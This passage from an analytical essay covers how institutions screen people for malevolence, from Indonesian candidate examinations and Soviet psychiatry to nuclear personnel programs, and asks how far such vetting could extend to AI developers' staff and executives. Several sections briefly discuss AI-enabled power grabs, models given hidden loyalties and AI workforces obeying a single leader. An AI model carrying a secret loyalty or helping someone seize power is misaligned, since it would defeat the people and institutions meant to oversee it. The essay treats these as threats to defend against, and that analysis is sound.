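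Indonesia has the closest modern equivalent. Its election commission (KPU) set out the procedure in *Technical Guidance for the Evaluation of the Mental and Physical Competence* (2004). Candidates for president and vice president spent about seven hours at an army hospital in Jakarta. The examination included an hour-long psychiatric interview and 90 minutes for the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that psychologists use to look for mental disorders. One of its scales was designed to detect psychopathic tendencies. The medical team's verdict was final, and no outside doctor's findings could overturn it.

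The KPU issued its guidance on April 22, 2004, and examinations began four days later. Abdurrahman Wahid, a former president who was nearly blind and had suffered two strokes, was the first candidate to fail. *Fitness tests for candidates in Jakarta* (Go, 2004) reports that his supporters thought the procedure existed to keep him out. Voters could not judge whether they were right, because the KPU released only pass or fail grades. Indonesia's two highest courts had already rejected Wahid's challenges to the health rule, according to *Gus Dur loses appeal against health ruling* (AFP, 2004). He then sued the KPU, the health ministry and the doctors' association for $110 million, according to *Gus Dur sues over disqualification* (Straits Times, 2004).

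Personality has a larger role in the later rules. KPU's *Pedoman Teknis Standar Kemampuan Jasmani dan Rohani* (2020), which covers local elections, disqualifies candidates with a personality disorder. Its psychological standards include self-control, optimism and "moral character," meaning honesty and respect for moral values. They also include the ability to make a good impression in social situations, a standard many psychopathic people would easily meet. The guidelines for the 2024 presidential election, KPU's *Pedoman Teknis Pemeriksaan Kesehatan Bakal Calon Presiden dan Wakil Presiden*, state that a president must be healthy enough to put the public's interests above his own or his group's.

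That is close to a test for malevolence, but there is no sign that it has worked as one. All three pairs of candidates passed in 2023, and Tempo's *KPU Declares Running Presidential Candidates Pass Medical Check Up* (2023) reports that the KPU gave no details. One of those who passed, Prabowo Subianto, had left the army in 1998 after a council of officers examined his role in the abduction of activists by soldiers under his command. No court has tried him, and he won the election. A medical examination is not designed to investigate such conduct, whatever his responsibility for it.

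One district election shows how weak the psychological evidence can be. In 2016, a hospital declared an independent candidate for head of Aceh Tamiang district psychologically unfit. He also failed a second examination, ordered by the local election supervisors. Sartika's *Analisis Putusan Terhadap Pembatalan Calon Kepala Daerah Aceh Tamiang* reproduces the Supreme Court ruling of January 2017 that put him back on the ballot with about four weeks left to campaign. The court found that the examiners had used no clear, measurable standard and that their reports did not name them or give their findings. Another psychologist had testified that the candidate had no mental disorder.

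### The right to choose and the right to run

Some critics object on democratic grounds that voters, not doctors, should decide who is fit to govern. Courts have sometimes blocked mandatory drug tests for candidates, even though these are simpler and more accurate than tests of character. In 1997, the US Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law that required candidates for state office to pass a drug test. The court held that the tests were an unreasonable search because the state had shown no evidence of a drug problem among its politicians. In 2008, the Philippine Supreme Court ruled that legislators could not require drug tests for Senate candidates because the constitution already listed the qualifications for that office.

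Supporters of screening can reply that every democracy limits whom voters may choose, for example by age or citizenship, but those criteria are easier to verify than the result of a personality test, which examiners have to interpret. Publishing the results and letting voters decide would answer the objection better. After the 2004 election, ACE Project's *Recommendation 3 (Legal Framework) Indonesia 2004* proposed abolishing the health requirements but having independent examiners assess candidates and make the findings public. Parties could also replace a candidate who failed, according to an election commissioner quoted in The Jakarta Post (2018), so their supporters would still have someone to vote for.

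Publication does not resolve the charge of discrimination. Wahid argued that the health rule discriminated against disabled people, and people with dark traits might similarly object to being judged for a temperament they did not choose. Althaus and Baumann reply that existing selection procedures already favor inborn traits such as intelligence. They do, but an employer who hires someone cleverer does not publicly label the other applicants dangerous. The objection is strongest for people with dark traits who have always treated others decently, and it has little force against a rule based on what a candidate has done. Any test would also flag many harmless people, which is another reason not to exclude someone by score.

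Whoever appoints the examiners can decide who fails. Indonesia's 2020 rules bar doctors from examining candidates if they belong to a party, are related to a candidate or have treated one. This limits obvious bias, but a government can still put pressure on a hospital or a professional association. Examiners chosen jointly by rival parties might be harder for any one side to control, although the parties could agree to exclude an outsider who threatened them all.

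### Soviet political psychiatry

A state that controls both the examiners and the definition of illness can use diagnosis against its critics, as the Soviet Union did from the 1960s to the 1980s, when its psychiatrists declared many dissidents insane. Andrei Snezhnevsky, the country's most influential psychiatrist, promoted a broad diagnosis called "sluggish schizophrenia," which could apply to people with almost no ordinary symptoms. Psychiatrists could treat stubbornness or a desire to reform society as signs of it. Courts then sent the patient to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely, without having to prove a crime in a proper trial.

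Major General Pyotr Grigorenko, a war veteran, campaigned for the Crimean Tatars' right to return to the homeland Stalin had deported them from. After his arrest in 1969, psychiatrists in Tashkent found him sane. The Serbsky Institute in Moscow overruled them and diagnosed a paranoid personality with "reformist ideas," and he remained confined until 1974. Semyon Gluzman, a young psychiatrist in Kyiv, helped write an independent report that found Grigorenko sane, and received seven years in a labor camp followed by exile. After Grigorenko left the Soviet Union, American psychiatrists examined him and found no mental illness.

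Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that governments could falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths. A diagnosis of malevolence might be even easier to abuse than a diagnosis of schizophrenia, since a ruler could present any rebellion as antisocial. Defenders of screening can answer that failing a test would only keep someone out of office, whereas Soviet dissidents diagnosed with schizophrenia lost their freedom. But a government that had officially declared an opponent dangerous would have an excuse to go further.

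The Tashkent psychiatrists reached the right answer in Grigorenko's case, but a more powerful institution could replace their verdict with its own. This suggests that a fair system would need published criteria, a second opinion that the government could not suppress, and an independent court able to overturn the result. The candidate in Aceh Tamiang had such a court. The medical result was final under the regulations, but the judges still examined how the doctors had reached it.

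### The Goldwater rule

Psychiatrists could also warn the public about politicians who refuse to be examined. American psychiatrists tried this in 1964, when the magazine *Fact* asked all 12,356 of them whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the job. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said no, 657 said yes and 571 said they did not know enough to answer. Some offered diagnoses, and one compared his mental makeup to Hitler's and Stalin's. Goldwater lost the election and successfully sued the magazine for libel.

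In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted the Goldwater rule, which bars its members from offering a professional opinion about a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak. Members may still explain psychiatric matters in general. In 2017 the association clarified that the rule covers opinions about a public figure's behavior as well as formal diagnoses. The same year, psychiatrists and other mental health professionals published a book arguing that the sitting president was dangerous and that they had a duty to warn the public.

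The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld and two colleagues argued in 2018 that the Goldwater Rule reflects a mistaken faith in interviews. A manipulative person may charm an interviewer for an hour, but a politician's public record can cover decades. Their argument has merit, since reports from people who know someone often predict behavior better than that person's own answers. Gluzman also diagnosed Grigorenko from afar, and his report was more accurate than the official one, which was based on an examination.

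The *Fact* survey is still a good argument for the rule. The psychiatrists who replied disagreed about Goldwater, and many of them had probably let their politics decide their answers. A psychiatrist's title can also make a political opinion look like a medical finding. A good compromise would let psychiatrists explain what particular conduct tends to predict, while journalists and witnesses established whether the politician had engaged in it. Establishing that a politician has had prisoners tortured, for example, does not require a diagnosis. The rule would not prevent screening with a candidate's consent, because the examiners would have met the candidate and have permission to publish.

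### Screening where rulers face no voters

A malevolent ruler can do the most harm in an autocracy, where examiners have the least power to stop him. Iran's Guardian Council can bar candidates for president, and in 2024 it approved only six of the 80 people who registered. But the Supreme Leader appoints half of the council's members and also appoints the head of the judiciary, who nominates the other half. The council can therefore keep the system's critics out of office, but nobody outside the system can use it to protect Iranians from a cruel Supreme Leader.

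Colleagues can sometimes screen a leader while power is still divided. In May 1924, senior Bolsheviks heard a note in which Lenin proposed replacing Stalin as general secretary. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, who saw Trotsky as the greater threat, helped Stalin keep the post. Stalin had both of them shot in 1936. In 1953, within four months of Stalin's death, his successors arrested Lavrentiy Beria, who had retaken control of the secret police, and they had him shot that December. They knew his record, but they acted mainly because they feared becoming his next victims.

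Formal tests would have added little in either case, since the people choosing a leader had worked with the candidates for years. Better evidence might persuade a few undecided colleagues that a rival was more dangerous than he seemed. It could also help foreign governments decide which faction or exile leader to support. But once a ruler controls the police, he can choose his own examiners, and anyone who fails him risks being imprisoned, as Gluzman was.

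## Vetting the people who build and control advanced AI

Screening for malevolence may be easier to start in AI companies than in politics, at least for people the companies hire. A company does not need voters' consent to screen its staff, and it can reject an applicant without proving that the person is dangerous.

### Who would be screened

Staff who can copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are an obvious group to screen. RAND, an American research organization, warns that anyone who stole the weights could abuse the model almost without restraint. Other people could do as much harm without stealing anything.

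| Group | What a malevolent member could do | Main obstacle to screening |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and executives | Decide whom the AI obeys, or give it a hidden loyalty | Often nobody above them can insist on a test |
| Directors | Protect or appoint a dangerous chief executive | The executives they oversee may help choose them |
| Staff with access to weights or safeguards | Steal a model or remove its limits | Employment law |
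| People whose feedback trains models | Reward cruel or vengeful answers | A large, changing workforce, often hired through contractors |
| Candidates for brain emulation | Become the original of a huge number of copies | The technology does not exist |

A single person who rates a model's answers has little influence, because developers combine the judgments of many raters. The people who write the raters' instructions have more influence. With brain emulation, by contrast, one person's character could be copied millions of times. But a developer would need only a few candidates and could spend years examining each one.

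### When to test, and what follows from failing

Jamie Harris, who runs a talent-search organization, proposed in 2024 that employers test people for malevolence when hiring them, before promoting them and during regular reviews. An employer could reject everyone above a fixed score or consider the score alongside other information. Harris expected employers to accept the less strict approach first. Smaller AI companies and organizations linked to effective altruism could try the tests before the leading AI companies did, and firms that screen job applicants might eventually sell the tests at a profit.

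Harris was most optimistic about testing at the hiring stage, because employers already check applicants and find it easier to reject an applicant than to dismiss an employee. But hiring tests miss founders, who were never hired and still run several of the leading AI companies. Testing every applicant also produces many false alarms. A test that wrongly flags one harmless person in ten would flag about 500 people in a company of 5,000, but only about five among the 50 with the most dangerous access. A company could investigate those five properly. Clare_Diane argues on the EA Forum that even expensive tests may be worth using when very few positions are involved.

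In the 2023 essay on malevolent control of AI, Buhler asks researchers to work out who would hold the decisive positions, study traits outside the dark tetrad, such as unforgivingness and stubborn pride, and identify the behavior colleagues should watch for. Buhler's practical suggestions include background checks, giving sensitive information only to highly trusted people, and preventing anyone from making a crucial decision alone. The last would help even if every test for malevolence failed. Buhler also acknowledges that ordinary security might already stop many malevolent people, and that publicizing the danger might give some of them ideas.

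### Security clearances

Governments have long vetted people before trusting them with secrets. American officials use a background investigation and a long questionnaire to judge applicants for a top-secret clearance against 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign ties, debts, drug use, crime and psychological conditions. Applicants must say on the questionnaire whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with antisocial personality disorder, but a callous person who has never seen a psychiatrist can truthfully answer no.

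Investigators used to repeat these checks only every few years. Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps* explains that breaches by insiders such as Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden led the government to replace periodic reviews with continuous vetting, under a reform that began in 2018.

Manning and Snowden both said they acted to expose wrongdoing. AI companies that copied a vetting system designed to stop people like them would be screening more for loyalty than for kindness. They would probably let through a discreet and patriotic sadist, and they might reject an employee who would have exposed a cruel executive.

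### The nuclear Personnel Reliability Program

The US military applies stricter checks to people who handle nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) requires a background investigation, a review of medical and personnel records, drug testing and an interview with the official who decides whether to certify the person. Certified people must report their own problems and any worrying behavior by colleagues. The warning signs include dishonesty, personality disorders and a pattern of aggressive or antisocial conduct.

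The certifying official can suspend someone for three months at a time, up to a year, while looking into a concern. Loss of confidence in a person's reliability is enough to remove them, though a second official must review the decision.

The program removed 5,128 of 119,625 people (4.3 percent) in 1975 and 1,900 of 66,510 (2.9 percent) in 1990, according to *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991). The highest annual rate listed was 5.0 percent, in 1978.

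| Reason for removal, 1975–1990 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court-martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

Only one of these categories explicitly covers character, and it also includes physical and mental illness. The program mostly removed people who might be careless or intoxicated, which is sensible around nuclear weapons but gives little evidence of how well it would find cruel people. The figures also don't show how many dangerous people it missed.

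Some of its failures became public. In July 1989, a certified technician from a missile submarine based at Bangor, Washington, suffocated an elderly couple in their home. Six months later, another certified technician from the same base shot three people dead and then killed himself. At the national homicide rate of the time, a group the size of the certified workforce, then 76,588 people, would have committed six or seven killings a year, so these two cases do not prove that the screening was useless.

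According to GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, the second man's colleagues knew that he carried an unauthorized handgun, drank heavily and talked about having no problem with killing anyone. This information never reached the officials responsible for his certification. A Pentagon official told GAO that reports from peers rarely alerted supervisors to problems. Employees would presumably be even slower to report a chief executive who controlled their careers.

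The program has since become much smaller. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* reported 10,603 certified people at the end of 2016, plus 36,464 Air Force security staff under a separate scheme. The military was still checking far more people than would need access to one company's model weights.

The US Department of Energy, which builds the nuclear weapons, has a similar scheme. The department's *What Is the HRP?* describes continuous evaluation to identify people whose judgment or reliability may be impaired, including by personality disorders. Its regulations require an interview with a psychologist every year and a written psychological test every three years. This is probably the closest existing precedent for testing the character of people who work with a dangerous technology, but the examiners look for impaired judgment, and a self-controlled sadist's judgment may not be impaired.

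Both schemes select people partly for their willingness to do the job. The military's criteria include "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty," and Major Hering lost his missile duty because he asked a question about launch orders. An AI company that selected staff this way might remove the people most likely to refuse a cruel order.

### Fit and proper tests in banking

Bank regulators vet candidates for senior positions, mainly by considering what they have done. A British bank cannot appoint a chief executive until regulators have approved the candidate as "fit and proper," which means honest, competent and financially sound. The bank must obtain references from the candidate's employers over the past six years and reassess its senior managers every year. The European Central Bank vets the directors of the largest banks in the euro area in a similar way.

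Under such a system, British regulators excluded Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, for lack of integrity without needing a diagnosis, but not quickly enough to have helped in an emergency. In 2018 they fined him £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but he kept his job. In 2023 they banned him from senior roles in finance for approving a letter that misled them about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025, nearly four years after he had left the bank.

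The chief executive of an AI company does not need a regulator's approval to take the job. A government could introduce this requirement, but whoever controlled the regulator could use it to replace independent executives with obedient ones.

### Legal limits on testing employees

The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts employers' use of psychological tests that count as medical examinations. An employer cannot require a medical examination before offering someone a job, and can require one after the offer only if everyone entering the same kind of job has to take it. Examinations of existing staff must be related to the job and necessary for the business. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, the questionnaire Indonesia gave its presidential candidates, counted as a medical examination because it can reveal mental disorders.

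A test that diagnosed psychopathy would probably fall under the same rule, while an ordinary questionnaire about honesty usually would not. A company might be able to justify a medical test for the few people able to steal a powerful model, but would struggle to justify one for its whole staff. A separate 1988 law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. The European Union also prohibits employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or bodies, except for medical or safety reasons, which could rule out some tests of involuntary reactions.

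Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a California law on background checks that employers hire outside firms to conduct. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the check, get written consent and let the person request a copy of the report. An expert on economic espionage told the US Senate that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because the company would have to reveal the check to a suspected spy. Disclosure also protects an honest employee from a false accusation by a rival.

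Under all of these laws, founders and executives can still take a test voluntarily and publish the result, but they have little reason to do so unless investors, staff or governments ask.

### What AI companies check now

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends that companies run programs to detect insider threats, give employees only the access they need, require two or more people to approve critical operations, log what staff do, and look for unusual activity. The advice doesn't cover employees' character, which is reasonable for preventing theft because the controls work on bribed and careless employees as well as malevolent ones.

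Vetting individuals is becoming a matter of national security. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told defense and intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies, and these partnerships may include help with "personnel vetting." Just Security proposes matching the checks to each person's access. Most employees would need only basic screening, while the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. As with security clearances, the main concerns are foreign influence and money troubles.

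Contractors are another gap in vetting. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorized users reached an unreleased Anthropic model through an outside contractor's access. Careful vetting of Anthropic's own employees would not have prevented this.

*Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* comes closer to examining character by suggesting that companies try monitoring tools that draw on psychological or personnel data. It also recommends clear rules for whistleblowers. The two ideas could conflict, because managers could use a whistleblower's psychological data to discredit them.

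### Who oversees the people in charge

Staff vetting does not protect a company from its own leaders, whose power depends on who can overrule or replace them. Fortune described Anthropic's arrangement in October 2026, based on the company's filing to go public. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They lose this control if the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

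The arrangement keeps shareholders from forcing a change of course for profit, but also from taking control away from a founder they distrust. Sharing control among seven people offers some protection if one of them is malevolent, though as few as three could end up holding it. The trust is the main outside check, and its power has no end date but can be amended. The trustees could consider character when they choose directors, but the structure, as Fortune described it, does not require them to test anyone.

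Outsiders have also begun to work inside the companies. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. These assessors study models and safety practices. They might notice an executive concealing a dangerous result, but unlike bank regulators, they cannot declare an executive unfit.

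The newest commitments are broader but less specific. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The announced terms do not include examining anyone's character, but an auditor could still reduce the danger from a malevolent executive by checking whether one person can secretly change a model's training.

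This oversight works only if a board can act on what it learns. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. A law firm that later reviewed the dispute attributed it to a breakdown of trust and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

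The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, whom it distrusted, but could not make the dismissal last. It had given the staff little explanation, and many of them stood to lose money if the company collapsed. The board might have kept their support if it had found and published evidence of serious misconduct. The dispute is not evidence that Altman was malevolent, and the employees may have been right to support him.

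Employees could reverse the decision because OpenAI could not operate without them. If AI systems did most of a company's work, a threat to resign would matter much less, and the outcome would depend on whether those systems followed instructions from the board or the chief executive.

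## Whether preventing malevolent control is neglected, and how the remedies compare

Working on a serious danger may be a poor use of an extra person's time if enough people already work on it. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that tens of millions of people oppose violent ideologies or protect political stability and the rule of law. They argue that these people have probably already found and carried out many of the most cost-effective ideas. Few people work on detecting malevolent individuals or keeping them away from advanced technology, so an extra person could achieve more there.

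This reasoning assumes diminishing returns. If each doubling of the workforce produces the same amount of progress, an extra worker's contribution is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of people already working on the problem. If 10 million people work against tyranny and extremism and 30 work on malevolent individuals, one recruit to the small group achieves as much as about 330,000 recruits to the large one, provided the two problems are equally important and solvable.

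Neglected problems may not be equally solvable. Althaus and Baumann suggest several reasons why so few people have tried to develop manipulation-proof tests. The research would be difficult and expensive, companies and parties sometimes benefit from ruthless people, and most people overestimate their ability to judge character. There may be easy progress to make if overconfidence is the main reason, but additional researchers may achieve little if the main reason is difficulty.

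The size of the field also depends on how broadly it is defined. Many psychologists study dark traits, and governments employ investigators to vet people for sensitive posts. Hardly any of them ask which malevolent people might gain control of advanced AI, but a newcomer would still build on their work.

### Who works on it now

The literature on malevolent people and the long-term future is small. The EA Forum's page on the subject lists 37 posts. Judging by their titles, about ten are mainly about malevolent people, and Althaus and Buhler wrote half of those.

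The Center on Long-Term Risk funded Althaus's work on the 2020 essay and planned to make malevolence its second focus area in 2021. It has since turned to other subjects. Its *2025 Plans* assigned most of that year's research effort to experiments with language models. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, its research mainly concerns conflict and cooperation involving powerful AI systems. It was trying to raise $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget.

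More people work on the broader danger that a small group could use AI to take control. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, counted a few dozen people, not all of them full-time, at a handful of organizations. The only public round of grants she knew of in September 2025 was worth $4 million, though private funders offered more. By comparison, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. These counts are rough, and the field has probably grown since Hadshar's count.

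### How 80,000 Hours rates the problem

In 2022, 80,000 Hours called malevolent actors a "potential highest priority area." It now rates the problem "sometimes recommended," explaining that it knows of fewer good opportunities to work on malevolence than on its top problems, and it describes its profile of the problem as exploratory. It still says that very little work on malevolence exists, and a staff member told a reader on the EA Forum that such issues were mostly even more neglected than AI safety.

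In June 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) placed a related problem, AI-enabled power grabs, near the top of the list and dropped an older entry on stable totalitarianism. 80,000 Hours thought power grabs might deserve additional people even more than AI takeover does, because so few work on them, but acknowledged that closer study could make them look less pressing. By July 2026, the website's menu listed extreme power concentration as a core problem and s-risks as an emerging priority, but did not mention malevolent actors.

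The change reflects a choice to work on what any ruler could do with AI, whatever their character, more than a judgment that malevolence matters little. The ratings are also weak evidence either way. 80,000 Hours says in *Our list of the most pressing world problems* that its ordering is surely wrong in some ways, and Hadshar describes her profile in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* as an interim overview rather than a consensus.

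### Constitutions, courts and elections

One could argue that preventing malevolent control is not neglected, because societies have worked on it for centuries. David Hume wrote in 1741 that, in designing a government, "every man ought to be supposed a knave." Separated powers, independent courts and regular elections restrain a cruel ruler without anyone having to identify him as cruel. Althaus and Baumann largely agree, and think people have probably already discovered and adopted many of the best political remedies, including democracy.

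Their case for further work is therefore strongest where the old institutions might fail, as they could under a government with an obedient AI workforce. Hadshar adds that governments now have an economic interest in healthy, productive citizens because they pay taxes. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that interest would disappear even if elections continued.

The way a society fills its offices also affects how likely malevolent people are to gain power. Althaus and Baumann note that people who are chosen by lot or who inherit a throne are about as likely to be malevolent as anyone else. Open competition can put more malevolent people in office if it rewards ruthlessness, or fewer if voters value honesty.

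### The remedies side by side

Researchers have not compared the costs of these remedies systematically, so the entries below are rough judgments.

| Remedy | How it would help | Evidence | Cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening individuals | Keeps malevolent people out of powerful posts | Weak for people who try to cheat | High for research, low for testing a few people | False accusations and political abuse |
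| Separation of powers | Lets others block a cruel decision | Strong for human governments | Slower decisions | Failure once AI replaces the people who could refuse |
| Safeguards against AI-enabled coups | Make AI refuse to help seize power | Early tests only | Modest for developers | Whoever controls training can remove them |
| Information security | Stops outsiders and staff from stealing or altering AI | Good for ordinary theft, poor against capable states | High | Secrecy that also protects executives |
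| Compute governance | Denies hostile regimes the chips they need | Mixed | Lost sales and diplomatic tension | More power for those who control the chips |
| Whistleblowing and journalism | Expose misconduct early | Individual cases | Low | Retaliation, or false stories |
| Reducing fanaticism | Leaves fewer people who want mass punishment | Some for small changes in belief | Very high across a whole society | Backlash, or suppression of dissent |
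| Genetic selection | Lowers the share of people born with strong dark tendencies | Little for dark traits | High, with decades of delay | Eugenics and selection for obedience |

Screening is a poor main defense because it does not restrain the people it misses, whereas Buhler's rule against anyone making a crucial decision alone would still apply to them.

### Limiting what one person can do

Hadshar's remedies include training AI to follow the law, auditing models for secret loyalties, and testing the documents that set out how models should behave. She also suggests writing contracts between developers and governments so that neither side gains too much influence, and giving legislators and auditors access to capabilities too dangerous to release.

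Some of these measures reduce one risk but increase another. Closer government oversight makes it harder for a company's chief executive to seize power, but easier for an official to do so. People who work on the subject disagree about which is the greater threat. Strict security protects a model from theft, but the secrecy involved can also hide an executive's plans from the public. The better measures avoid this tradeoff. For example, an audit for hidden loyalties can expose tampering by anyone, whether in the company, the government or a foreign intelligence service.

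Compute governance means controlling or tracking the chips that train and run AI. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* compares it to restrictions on uranium, which slowed the spread of nuclear weapons so much that only nine states have them. The comparison is imperfect because chips have many ordinary uses, and a thief can copy a trained model but not a bomb. The essay concedes that export controls may raise tensions with China and encourage it to build its own chip industry. Export controls also do nothing to stop a malevolent person in the country that controls the chips.

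As a safeguard aimed directly at suffering, the essay proposes that any founding charter for a world with superintelligent AI should ban deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. The ban would protect victims even in territories that fanatics governed, if someone had the power and the will to enforce it there.

### Whistleblowers and reporters

People close to a malevolent leader often know more than any examiner could learn. Althaus has become less optimistic about technological measures and more optimistic about modest ones that help these people speak, such as prizes and legal funding for whistleblowers, and investigative journalism.

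One episode illustrates how these measures can work, though it did not involve cruelty. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their vested equity if they criticized the company. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce those terms. The investigation was fairly cheap, and it removed an obstacle to future warnings.

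California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at large AI developers. The law mainly concerns catastrophes such as those involving weapons or cyberattacks, so an employee who reported only that an executive was vindictive might not be protected.

Journalism probably has the most influence before a party or company has committed itself to a leader. Once supporters are loyal to a leader, they dismiss damaging stories as attacks by the other side. Whistleblowing also requires witnesses, so if AI systems replace the staff around a leader, there may be nobody left to call a reporter unless developers train the systems to alert an outside body.

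### Why the fanaticism essay favors AI remedies

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reviews many political remedies, from defending free speech to admitting more skilled immigrants, and concludes that none is exceptional on importance, tractability and neglectedness combined. Governments and charities already spend enormous sums on them. Spending that money slightly better could still be valuable, but one more researcher is unlikely to make much difference.

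The evidence for particular reforms is also ambiguous. The essay cites the political scientist Lee Drutman's argument that proportional representation reduces polarization, because parties that demonize everyone else cannot find coalition partners. But the essay's own example of runaway polarization is Weimar Germany, which had one of the purest systems of proportional representation in the world. The combined vote of Communists and Nazis there rose from 13 percent in 1928 to 56 percent in 1933.

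The essay rates AI-related remedies as more neglected and plausibly able to achieve more with the same effort. A few companies and governments control the most advanced AI, so changing their practices could affect everyone who later uses it, and the effects may last. If transformative AI arrives by about 2030 and lets somebody lock in their values, keeping it away from fanatics during those few years matters more than slowly reducing the number of fanatics.

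AI could also spread good reasoning more cheaply than teachers or campaigners. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. However, the participants had agreed to talk to the AI, and a committed fanatic might not.

The AI's own character might matter as much as who owns it. The essay compares a universe of "misaligned super-Buddhas" with one of "super-Stalins". Humans would control neither, but the first would contain far less suffering, so the essay recommends testing models for fanatical traits and training them to be compassionate.

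This case for leverage is theoretical, since nobody has measured how much any of these remedies lowers the chance of a catastrophe. The essay calls most of its recommendations tentative. It also calls its division between political and AI remedies somewhat artificial, because chip controls and safety laws need competent governments to enforce them.

### Genetic selection against dark traits

The most controversial remedy is to influence which people are born. Althaus and Baumann cite research attributing about 30 to 50 percent of the variation in adult personality to genes. They also cite a small 2008 twin study by Vernon and colleagues, which estimated the figure at 31 percent for Machiavellianism, 59 percent for narcissism and 64 percent for psychopathy. These percentages describe differences within a population, not how much of any one person's personality comes from genes.

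Parents who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) can already pay companies such as Orchid and Nucleus Genomics to rank their embryos by genetic scores, which add up the small effects of many genes. The scores cover disease risks and, at some companies, traits such as intelligence. When Althaus and Baumann wrote, no such service screened for dark traits. More powerful methods, such as breeding several generations of embryos in a laboratory or synthesizing a whole genome, were still far off.

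Ordinary embryo selection would have a small effect unless genetic scores became much better. If a score predicts a fraction R² of the variation in a trait, choosing the lowest-scoring of several embryos lowers the trait by about k√(R²/2) standard deviations, where k depends on the number of embryos and is 1.16 for five. R² is halved because embryos from the same parents share much of their genetic variation.

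| Variation the score predicts | Average reduction | Share of children above the old 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.08 standard deviations | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.26 standard deviations | 0.4% |
| 30% | 0.45 standard deviations | 0.2% |

Genetic studies of personality are still weak, so the row for 1 percent is the most realistic. Even if 5 percent of all children were born through IVF and all their parents selected this way, the share of the whole generation above the old threshold would fall only from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. Delay is a bigger problem, because a child born in 2027 could not become president of the United States until 2062, long after many researchers expect transformative AI.

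Althaus and Baumann do not advocate genetic enhancement. They argue that if people adopt it anyway, especially to create extraordinarily intelligent children, selecting against sadism and psychopathy would be important. They would select against only extreme levels of such traits, since people with no suspicion or ambition might be easy to exploit.

They consider public advocacy premature and recommend research instead, because they see serious dangers in the technology. A totalitarian government could label independence an "antisocial tendency" and breed it out of the population. Ruling classes could use the technology to entrench themselves, and people might come to regard unenhanced or enhanced humans as less than human.

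Research on dark traits also has risks. One proposal is for personal genomics companies such as 23andMe to offer their customers tests of these traits, which would give geneticists a huge sample. But 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, and its customers' data passed to a new owner. If customers had taken such tests, the new owner would have received their psychopathy scores along with their genetic data.

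### Whether nearly every moral view agrees

Althaus and Baumann believe that keeping malevolent people from power is good according to "almost all moral perspectives." This is plausible as a claim about the goal, since utilitarians, Christians, liberals and most retributivists would all prefer not to live under a sadistic ruler.

People who agree on preventing malevolent control still disagree about the methods. The Catholic Church opposes IVF and the destruction of embryos, so it would reject genetic selection however well it worked. Someone who thinks people should be judged only by their conduct could object to personality tests, even accurate ones. Export controls deny useful technology to millions of harmless people who live under a bad government. Whistleblower protection and rules requiring joint decisions face much less moral opposition.

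People with similar values can also disagree about consequences. Hadshar considers the objection that concentrated power might reduce other dangers, since a single AI developer would have no rivals to race against and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. Someone worried mainly about extinction might therefore accept more risk of tyranny. Hadshar replies that regulation and better safety research could reduce those dangers without a monopoly, and that the struggle to become the monopolist could itself be dangerous, but she leaves the net effect open. Someone concerned mainly with suffering, by contrast, may see little benefit in a measure that helps civilization survive without improving how it treats its victims.

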